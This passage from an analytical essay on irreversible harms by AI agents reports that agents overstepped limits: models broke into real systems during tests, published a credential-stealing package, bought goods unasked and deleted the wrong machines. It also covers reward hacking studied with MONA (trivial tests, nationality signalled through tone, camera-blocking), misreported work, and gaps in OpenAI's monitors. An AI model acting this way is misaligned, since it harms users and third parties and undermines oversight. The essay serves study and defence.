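Of gaming, error and overreach, this looks most like overreach, because the agent carried on with its assigned research after being refused. It may also have been pursuing a score, since the run was part of training or evaluation, but the published evidence doesn't establish this.

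OpenAI has since become faster at noticing intrusions. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much shorter than twelve weeks and would be enough time to close a weakness before many others found it, but an agent can copy a file in far less time.

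Australia has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the case, including compulsory reporting of such incidents within a fixed time. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

### Anthropic's three incidents

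Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three cases the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. When it published, it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

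The most serious case, in Anthropic's view, involved Claude Opus 4.7. The model obtained credentials for one company's software and infrastructure and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company. The package collected that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

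The software registry's automatic defences removed the package after an hour, which prevented more downloads. By then, 15 systems had run the code and the model had the security company's credentials. To contain the damage, the company needed to replace those credentials and check everything they gave access to, but it didn't know this.

Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests. It therefore blames the set-up more than the models' aims. This explanation is reasonable for most of what happened, and under the earlier distinctions it would make the incidents largely errors. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued anyway. Anthropic has an interest in the milder explanation, and it has asked METR to review the cases.

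These incidents support premise 3, about late discovery, better than the famous deletions do. Copying is hard to notice because it leaves the original in place and the software running. Services Australia and both companies that Anthropic reached learned of the intrusions from the developer whose model was responsible, and the developers found the intrusions by searching old records. A smaller developer that kept no transcripts might never have found them.

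The total is also still uncertain. OpenAI told ITPro that its wider review was continuing (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

### The result posted on GitHub

A disclosure can be permanent but do little harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better training technique. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it posted them on GitHub, where the contest's rules called for them.

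OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already learned the technique from it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, which was taking part in another company's test and credited OpenAI's model. OpenAI lost whatever advantage there was in keeping the technique private, and the contest gained some faster entries. If the model had posted an unreleased product plan or a customer's data in the same way, closing the post quickly would have been just as ineffective, and the harm would have been much greater.

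### Who can reverse a payment

Lost money is easier to replace than lost secrecy. Any $4,000 can replace the $4,000 a person lost, though they may have gone without the use of it in the meantime. The harder part is finding someone who can return the money or has a duty to. This depends heavily on the payment method, as the American rules show.

| Method | Who can reverse it | Usual grounds | Time limit |
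|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder's bank, though the merchant can contest it | Fraud, goods that never arrived or were not as described, a duplicate or wrong amount | Usually about 120 days from the payment or the expected delivery |
| Ordinary bank transfer (ACH) | The sender, through its bank | A duplicate, the wrong recipient or the wrong amount | Five banking days after settlement |
| Instant payment (RTP or FedNow) | Nobody without the recipient side's agreement | The sender can ask for the money back, but has no right to a reversal | None, but the money may be gone within minutes |
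| Cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin | Only the recipient, by sending it back | Whatever persuades the recipient | None |

Suppose the ordering firm judges its agent by the number of overdue invoices. The agent brings the number to zero by paying every invoice without checking any, including one for $4,000 from a fraudster posing as a supplier. The firm discovers the fraud 30 days later, when the real supplier asks for its money. If the agent paid by card, the firm can still dispute the charge because the goods never arrived. If it paid by ordinary transfer, the period for reversing the payment has passed, and a fraudulent invoice might not have been a valid ground for reversal. If it used an instant payment or cryptocurrency, the firm gets the money back only if the fraudster chooses to return it.

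If the agent had instead paid the real supplier twice, the payment method would hardly matter, because the firm could ask the supplier for a refund or for credit on the next order.

An exchange can freeze stolen cryptocurrency if the thief moves it to an account there, and the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze those tokens. They have to act before the thief moves the money on, so a 30-day delay in detection usually rules out both options.

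### Whether the agent's payment was authorised

A bank may also have to refund a consumer for an unauthorised payment even when it can't recover the money. In the United States, Regulation E, which covers most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, requires banks to refund most or all of an unauthorised transfer. Customers should report the transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that lists it.

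Under this rule, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. The rule excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the means of access, such as a card and its PIN, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. According to the official commentary, the exclusion applies even when the person exceeds the customer's permission. For example, a man who lends his brother a debit card to buy groceries bears the loss if the brother withdraws $500.

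Regulation E does not mention AI agents, and it defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that the customer made the payment using the agent as a tool, or that the company running the agent made it using account access the customer had provided. The customer would probably lose either way. The customer's case would be stronger if the agent had used a bank login that nobody gave it, just as the agent at PocketOS used a Railway token that nobody had given it. Courts or regulators could still decide differently.

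In February 2025, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs that he could have delivered. Operator already had access to his account with the delivery service Instacart, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip. Fowler had asked only for a search, and OpenAI had designed Operator to seek confirmation before buying anything.

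Credit cards come under a separate American rule, Regulation Z, which has a similar test. Use of a card counts as unauthorised only if the person who used it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Fowler had given Operator access to the account, and the eggs were for him, so a claim of unauthorised use would have been weak. Instacart or OpenAI could still have refunded him, and a company might well refund $31 to keep a customer. The legal position would matter more for a larger purchase, such as a $3,000 sofa.

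Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. For many business transfers, American law makes the firm responsible for the payment if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. An agent that logs in with the firm's own credentials will normally pass that procedure, so the firm will have to try to recover the money from the recipient or the agent's supplier rather than the bank.

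Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, notes that in July 2026 Australian ministers listed commerce by AI agents among the consumer risks they wanted to address. This does not settle who pays for an agent's mistake.

Computing bills are a milder case because the supplier can cancel the charge, even though the computing time can't be recovered. An agent that keeps retrying a failed job, for example, can rent machines all weekend. Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund. A leaked key can also run up a bill. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found an attacker watching public GitHub pages for AWS keys and using them to mine cryptocurrency at the owners' expense. A fixed spending limit protects against both problems if the supplier enforces it and the agent can't raise it.

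### Compensation and containment

The recipient, a bank, an insurer or the agent's developer can compensate the victim for most losses of money. The developer's liability will often depend on its contract with the user. If an anonymous thief takes the money, the victim can be compensated only if someone else agrees or is required to pay. A small firm that can't pay its staff in the meantime may close before the compensation arrives.

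A key leak can be fully repaired if nobody has used the key, because the owner can replace it with a new one that does the same job and make the old one worthless. For example, Codatus exposed keys for only 60 seconds, and no outsider reached them. Once a stranger has used a key, the owner can contain the harm but not undo it, by revoking the key, finding whatever else it opened and warning the people affected.

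Copied data is the hardest to deal with. If a known company has the copy, the victim can ask it to delete the data but has to trust that it has found every copy. If strangers have it, the victim can only try to limit what they do with it. A bank can replace stolen card numbers and refund fraudulent charges, so money covers much of that harm. A patient whose diagnosis has reached her employer may get a settlement, but her employer will still know. Some disclosures, like the training technique on GitHub, turn out to hurt almost nobody, but a firm can't know in advance who will read what its agent has posted. Waghmare and Sufi are therefore right to bar firms from lowering the irreversible rating of a disclosure.

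## What an agent can learn from mistakes that are permanent

After an agent has leaked a customer's files, its developers can still teach the next version not to do it. Premise 4 is that this learning does not compensate the people already harmed. Most results in learning theory, the mathematical study of how agents improve with experience, do not account for the harm to those people. An agent can succeed by the usual measure despite making any number of harmful mistakes, as long as they become rare.

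### What regret measures

Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, the shortfall between the payoff it collects and what the best policy would have collected. In the standard setting, the agent meets $T$ situations in turn. It takes an action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ and earns a payoff $\mu(x_t, y_t)$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the agent's regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(x_t, \pi^*(x_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(x_t, y_t).$$

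A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so its average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. If regret equals $\sqrt{T}$, the agent is 100 points behind after 10,000 steps and 1,000 points behind after a million. Its average shortfall falls from 0.01 points to 0.001, but its total losses rise tenfold. This is acceptable for an agent that picks advertisements, where a bad choice costs a fraction of a cent, but it doesn't help a firm that had to close because of an early mistake by its agent.

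Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Most algorithms that learn on the job in effect try every behaviour and keep what works, so their guarantees hold only if the agent can recover from the behaviours that fail. Some models assume that the agent's actions have no permanent effect. Others return the agent to its starting point at intervals, like a coding exercise with a fresh copy of the files, or assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. That last assumption fails for the ordering firm, which cannot restore its order histories once the only copy is gone.

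Comparing an agent with the best anyone could do from its current state also assumes recovery, though less obviously. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so any agent that can only learn by trying them has to guess. An agent that lands in Hell then scores perfectly by this measure, because every action there is equally bad. But it falls behind an agent that chose Heaven on every one of the remaining $T-1$ steps.

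### Ten situations with one fatal action each

Imagine that an agent's job includes ten kinds of situation. Each kind offers two actions, one safe and one catastrophic, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it guesses the first time it meets each kind, its chance of surviving all ten is

$$0.5^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%.$$

An agent that acts without asking gets through about one kind of task, on average, before it makes the fatal choice. If it instead asks a person once about each of the ten kinds and remembers the answers, it survives all ten. Over 1,000 tasks, it interrupts someone ten times.

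If everything else stays the same but a wrong action only loses the agent one point and lets it continue, the guesser can expect to make about five mistakes, one in each kind of task where its first guess was wrong. It never repeats them, so over 1,000 tasks it is right 99.5% of the time, and a theorist would reasonably call it a fast learner. When mistakes are permanent, the same behavior gives it a 0.1% chance of survival.

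Asking is only as reliable as the answers. If the person is right 99% of the time, the agent's chance of surviving all ten kinds is about 90%. The agent also has to notice that a situation is new. If it mistakes one new kind for an old one and reuses the old answer, its chance falls to about 50%, however good the person's advice is.

### A mentor and a product of probabilities

Plaut and colleagues turn this idea into a general model. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including fairly small ones such as a serious medical error. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe through all $T$ steps is therefore the product of the payoffs instead of their sum.

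Small risks compound because the chance of avoiding catastrophe over many actions is the product of the chances for each action. An agent with a 0.01% chance of catastrophe per action looks very safe on average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 actions is $0.9999^{10000}$, or about 37%.

The agent can consult a mentor, who follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$ and, when asked, shows the action he would take in the present situation. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own:

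$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

As $T$ grows, a successful agent's total regret must go to zero, and so must the share of steps on which it asks for help, since an agent that needs constant supervision saves nobody any work. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people find out whether a disaster happened but rarely how likely it was.

The model needs an assumption that lets advice about one situation carry over to another. Under this assumption, which the paper calls local generalisation, what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as what he would do in the current one. If $x$ and $x'$ are a distance $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ apart, using the advice from $x'$ in $x$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L \lVert x - x' \rVert$, for some constant $L$.

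Even with that assumption, the general result is that any agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof uses a longer version of the ten-kinds example. It divides the possible situations into many sections, in each of which one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky. Advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose an agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks for advice 1,000 times, with $L = 1$. It has advice for at most a tenth of the sections and is wrong about half the time in the rest, so it takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

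The positive result applies when the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The agent has to know in advance a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must have a finite VC dimension. This means there is a limit to how many situations its policies can label in every possible combination. Policies of the form "refuse any deletion above a certain size" have a VC dimension of one, because no such policy can refuse a small deletion and allow a larger one. The situations must also arrive with some randomness, so that no adversary can pick each one exactly. (If an adversary can, the class has to meet a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension.)

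Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that meets both goals. The agent keeps a weight for every candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep the weights up to date. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is far from every recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. The random questions limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each difference can be. If a situation is described by $n$ numbers, regret falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$.

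The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless engineer becomes nearly as careless as he is. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps not use AI at all for an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Earning a reward with only one attempt

An agent can avoid every catastrophe by doing nothing useful. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent with a single attempt could also do its job well. The 2025 paper concludes that it can, under similar assumptions. In this setting, the agent's actions change the states it meets later, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the agent. Earlier work with mentors had reached comparable guarantees only for worlds with a finite number of states, where an agent with enough time can ask its mentor about every state.

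Plaut and colleagues run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards, so an agent in Hell no longer looks successful. They split the resulting regret into two parts. Action-based regret measures how much worse the agent acts than the mentor would in the agent's position. State-based regret measures how much worse that position is than the one the mentor would have reached.

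According to the paper, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Similarly, suppose an agent overwrites the firm's order histories on its first day, then handles every request as well as anyone could without them. Its action-based regret is close to zero from the second day on, but its state-based regret keeps growing because each customer who asks about an old order gets a worse answer than the mentor could have given.

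The central step in the proof is to show that regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times the regret from the catastrophe problem, when the catastrophe regret is measured as a sum instead of a product. Since the catastrophe regret shrinks to zero, total regret in reward grows more slowly than $T$. The step works because the agent never sees payoffs, so the earlier guarantee holds for every admissible definition of catastrophe at once. One such definition counts any drift into states the mentor would have avoided as a catastrophe.

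### From the theorems to language models

These results show what is possible, but Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One reason is the number of questions, which grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is again the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, an agent would ask on about 3% of a million steps in a one-dimensional world and about 53% in a ten-dimensional one. With ten dimensions, it would need $10^{22}$ steps to bring the rate down to 10%, and language models represent their inputs with thousands of dimensions.

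That comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the agent in the theorems begins with no knowledge. A language model has read a great deal about databases before it gets access to one, and it usually doesn't need to ask what a DELETE command does. The paper suggests that starting with a body of data could improve the results considerably.

The harder gap is that the algorithm relies on measuring exactly how far the present situation is from earlier ones. That amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Dangerous situations can also look ordinary, as they probably did to the agents at Replit and PocketOS. A test database and a live one can differ by a single word in an address, so an agent that compares only the text will find them almost identical. Local generalisation then fails unless the agent's description of the situation puts the two far apart.

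The theorems also assume that the agent observes the full state of its world, whereas the PocketOS agent could not see how powerful its token was or where the backups were. They further assume a mentor who always knows what he would do. Lemkin could not have been that mentor for Replit's agent, because he had never considered that he was working with a shared database.

Another difference matters more for gaming. An agent that never observes a reward and only tries to match its mentor has no score to game. A commercial coding agent has usually been trained heavily on scores, and it may skip a question because asking would slow it down or reveal that the task is unfinished. The theorems don't cover agents that have a reason not to ask.

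### When one loss teaches every other agent

Both papers study a single agent over a single lifetime. An optimist can fairly object that this setup is wrong because developers run thousands of copies of the same model. The lone agent in Hell has no other copies to benefit from its mistake, but when one copy of a deployed model makes a fatal mistake, all the others can learn from it.

The example with ten kinds of situation strongly supports this reply. If 10,000 copies guess, but every copy learns immediately from what happens to the first one that meets each kind, half of those ten first guesses will be wrong on average. The group then loses about five copies, and the other 9,995 know all ten answers. This raises the survival rate from 0.1% to about 99.95% without a mentor.

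Nearly all of that improvement comes from the words "at once". If all 10,000 copies meet a new kind on the same morning, about 5,000 of them fail before anyone has learned anything. Real deployments lie somewhere in between, and a simple count gives a rough idea of where. Let $M$ be the number of agents at work and $r$ the rate of irreversible harms per agent per day. Let $D$ now stand for the number of days until a fix has reached every agent, including the time people need to notice the problem. The expected number of harms before the fix is

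$$H \approx M \times r \times D.$$

If 10,000 agents each cause irreversible harm at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per day, and a fix takes 20 days, the expected number of harms before the fix is $10{,}000 \times 0.00001 \times 20 = 2$. Without a fix, the same agents would cause about 36 harms in a year, so the lesson prevents some 34 of them. The lesson is valuable, but it benefits other customers. The two who were harmed would not be helped even if newer models turned out to be much less destructive.

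The rate is an assumption, and the formula treats it as constant. One update to a popular tool could change what a familiar command does and cause hundreds of harms on the same day. The effect of adding agents is also hard to see from the formula. With 10,000 agents, the first harm appears after about ten days, and with a million, after a little over two hours. The developer gets an earlier warning, but a 20-day wait now leads to 200 harms instead of two. To keep the total at two, the developer would have to find, fix and replace the faulty model everywhere in less than five hours.

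Insurance is a better answer to premise 4 than learning is. If each of the two harms costs $50,000, a charge of $10 per agent would cover both and leave the people harmed no worse off than anyone else. This works for lost money and for many lost records, but not for a leaked diagnosis.

The lesson also has to reach the agents that need it. Replit separated development databases from live ones, but that didn't protect PocketOS nine months later, because PocketOS's agent and servers came from other companies.

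### Training on foresight instead of outcomes

An agent trained without using outcomes could learn to avoid a bad one without anyone having to suffer it first. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method along these lines, though their main aim is to prevent gaming.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its immediate reward plus everything that follows from it:

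$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j > i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big].$$

MONA drops the second term. In its place an overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent learns to maximise

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the overseer's approval. The approval must not depend on what the action actually led to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

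This removes the incentive for gaming that takes several steps. An agent that weakens a test in the first step and passes it in the second earns nothing for the first step unless the overseer approves of weak tests. Under ordinary training, the reward for passing the test reinforces both steps.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three small settings and gave the ordinary agents the same rewards as the MONA agents. In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

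In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinary model learned to pass the nationality along through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher favourably and called for careful consideration of an English teacher with the same income and expenses. The MONA model's decisions did not change when the researchers changed the nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

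The third is a grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the published results for a neural network trained on this game. The ordinary agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent, with perfect approval, never did, and it pushed in a single box as intended 99.9% of the time.

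In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run. A frozen copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the approval depended on how that decision turned out. The agent soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone again, and the copy acted on it. MONA is therefore close to the reverse of what Silver and Sutton advise. They worry that an expert's prejudgement stops agents from discovering anything the expert wouldn't have thought of, and MONA has that limit by design.

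The limit can make an agent much less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer scoring the move in advance would probably have marked it down, so an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning to play it. In Go, the final result is a perfect measure of success, so ignoring it only weakens the agent. In the coding experiment, the measure was flawed, and the agent that ignored it wrote better programs. How much capability an agent loses under MONA therefore depends on how far people can trust the outcomes they would otherwise train it on. In theory, if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the agent should do at least as well as the expert.

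A real overseer is less reliable than the perfect one in the grid game. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple trained classifiers, the agent in the best run never blocked the camera, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. The agent may have avoided blocking the camera only because it had barely learned to do anything.

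For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred ordinary debugging, which they call patching. They said patching assumes that developers can notice a problem, design a fix, and replace the faulty agent, all before it causes serious damage. They thought the assumption about timing was reasonable for systems of the time. It seems less reasonable after the Hugging Face breach, which came only days after OpenAI attempted a fix.

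Foresight also depends on harm that earlier victims suffered. An overseer today might disapprove of a volume deletion because he has read about PocketOS. But once he knows about the danger, he can mark down the action every time an agent proposes it in training, so agents can keep learning to avoid it without another customer losing a database.

MONA does not prevent harm that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step well below the size that could do unacceptable damage. That may be impossible for an agent with full access to a live system, as it was at PocketOS, where one request did all the damage.

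## Whether feedback has made agents less destructive

Developers can train agents to be more careful before a customer loses a database, by recreating dangerous situations and rewarding the agents for handling them safely. OpenAI began publishing results from this kind of training in November 2025, and they are the best evidence so far that feedback can make agents less destructive.

### Leaving a user's edits alone

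OpenAI publishes the results in system cards, which AI companies release with a model to describe how they tested it. The first results are in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models, which write and run code, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task.

Suppose an agent is rewriting a checkout page while its user corrects a price in the same file. The agent finds a line it didn't write, mistakes it for an error and resets the file to the last version committed to Git. The user hadn't committed the correction yet, so the reset erases the only copy.

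OpenAI trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded it for not reverting them. To check whether the training had worked, OpenAI then built a test that places a user's changes and data in the agent's way and measures whether the agent overwrites them. The score appears to be the share of runs in which the agent does no damage, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or the grading rule.

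| Model | Card with the score | Avoidance score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | November 2025 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | April 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | April 2026 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | July 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 |
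| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 |

The December score comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the April scores from its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and the July scores from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Terra and Luna are cheaper versions of Sol.

If the scores are shares of runs, the failure rate fell from 34% for GPT-5-Codex to 10% for GPT-5.5, a drop of about 70%. Chance would be unlikely to produce a drop that large unless the test is very small. The smaller differences are less informative. With 100 tasks, for example, chance would typically move a score near 0.88 by about three points, enough to change the order of GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5.

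Some of the improvement may have come from instructions. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts telling them to be cautious, and trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without relying on such prompts. OpenAI doesn't specify which models had the prompts, or whether GPT-5.5 kept them for the July comparison, so Sol's lower score isn't clear evidence that training had become less effective. A score of 0.83 without the prompts may even be better than 0.90 with them, because a firm that builds its own product on the model could leave them out.

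The July card also has a stricter measure, which requires the model to complete a difficult task correctly and leave the user's data intact. An agent that gets little done can still score well on avoidance alone. On the stricter measure, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. GPT-5.5 therefore failed the task in about half of the runs in which it left the user's data intact.

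The reward in this training came from a simulated user rather than a customer's experience, so the training is closer to the debugging loop that Byrnes describes than to the outcome feedback in the optimistic claim. This is better for customers, since nobody has to lose work for the model to learn. But the model practises only on dangers that the developers have thought to simulate.

### Cleaning up after itself

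A harder test shows that the early improvement was narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that agents are especially prone to destructive actions when asked to clean up or undo changes in a workspace where other people or agents are also active. In the test, the agent works through a long session of this kind and has to reverse its own changes without changing the user's work.

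When cleaning up, GPT-5.3-Codex preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases and reversed its own changes perfectly in 1%. It had scored 0.88 on the earlier test, so learning to respect a user's edits during a task had improved its clean-up very little. OpenAI then trained its models on clean-up as well. GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved the user's work in 53% of cases and reversed its own changes perfectly in 18%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 57% and 52%.

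Each problem shrank once OpenAI had identified it and trained against it, which is a reasonable argument for optimism. The remaining failures are still serious, since GPT-5.5 damaged or lost the user's work in 43% of these cases. The cases are difficult, so the figure doesn't estimate how often such damage happens in ordinary use.

Payments and messages are often harder to undo than file edits, and OpenAI tests whether its models ask the user to confirm before going ahead with them. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored a perfect 1.00 on both financial transactions and high-stakes communication, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 and 0.99. More training can raise these scores only slightly, but a real agent that skipped confirmation for 2% of its payments would still make 20 unconfirmed payments in every 1,000.

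### GPT-5.6 Sol and the wrong virtual machines

OpenAI also studies what its models do in realistic coding sessions. It takes past sessions by its own staff, cuts them off partway through and has a new model continue them. Another model simulates the outside systems, so the new model's actions don't affect real ones. A monitoring model then rates the last turn for misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4.

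Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking and uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen Sol take any.

OpenAI reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking each reached level 3 in 0.01% of these simulated turns. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse overall, but almost all of the difference was in low-severity behavior. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored the user's limits on code changes, or started acting when the user had only asked a question. The first of these is very close to the fault that the edits test was designed to detect, and it became more common in realistic sessions even though GPT-5.5 had the best score on that test.

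GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model for real work. The company describes the absolute rates as low. In one session, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking. It killed their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

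The user's objection prevented further damage, but it couldn't bring back the unsaved work if no other copy existed. Sol overreached, and may also have mistakenly believed that the substitutes were the right machines. Nothing in the summary suggests that Sol was trying to raise a score.

Gaming declined in some of the same card's tests. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also found no trace of "calculator hacking", a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1 Thinking and is apparently what the company elsewhere describes as using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. However, severe overreach became more common in coding. The coding sessions also included cheating on tasks and made-up research results, so the improvement in gaming wasn't general.

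OpenAI suspects that the increase in severe actions came partly from Sol's greater persistence, particularly at the highest reasoning settings. Instructions that stress persistence can strengthen this tendency. This is a problem for the optimistic claim that feedback makes agents less destructive, because real outcomes also reward persistence. Customers renew their contracts when an agent finishes more jobs, and an agent that keeps trying does.

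If greater persistence lets an agent complete one extra task in 20 but makes it destroy something valuable in one task in 10,000, it gains 500 completed tasks for every loss. Training on outcomes will then favor persistence unless the penalty for a loss is more than 500 times the reward for finishing a task. The training also has to include enough of these rare losses for the penalty to have any effect. Training on real outcomes can therefore make an agent more destructive, even when the outcomes are recorded correctly.

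Correction also depends on noticing the behavior. OpenAI's monitor caught 97.6% of level 3 cases in repeated checks of 21 real transcripts that staff had given that rating. To test it on unfamiliar misbehavior, the company removed each category from the monitor's instructions in turn. The monitor still gave 95% of current level 3 cases at least a 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3. At the time, OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so a new kind of destructive action could have gone uncorrected for longer than a familiar one. Sol's deletions are easier to catch in one respect, because it describes them more openly in its reasoning before carrying them out.

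### The improvement with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, seems to be less destructive than Sol in at least some settings. In realistic tests of browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, which the company says include unauthorised transactions and data loss.

OpenAI described Sol's overreach in July, called it a major focus of its research on future models, and reported an improvement about two months later, though in different kinds of work. This fits Greenblatt's optimistic view that developers would probably reduce such behavior greatly within a year. But Astra differs from Sol in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from training against overreach.

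Sol's increase in severe actions was in coding, which tests of browsing and office work don't cover. Sol had also been worse than GPT-5.5, so a model could improve on Sol and still be worse than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's severity levels aren't directly comparable from one card to another, so OpenAI would need to run Astra and GPT-5.5 on the same coding tasks to find out whether Astra has returned to GPT-5.5's level.

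OpenAI also monitors Astra while customers use it. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the monitoring system looks for signs such as unrequested destructive changes and can pause or end the activity. That should help when an agent does damage over many steps. To stop a single destructive request like the one at PocketOS, the monitor would have to intervene before the command ran.

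### Irreversible actions in ordinary use

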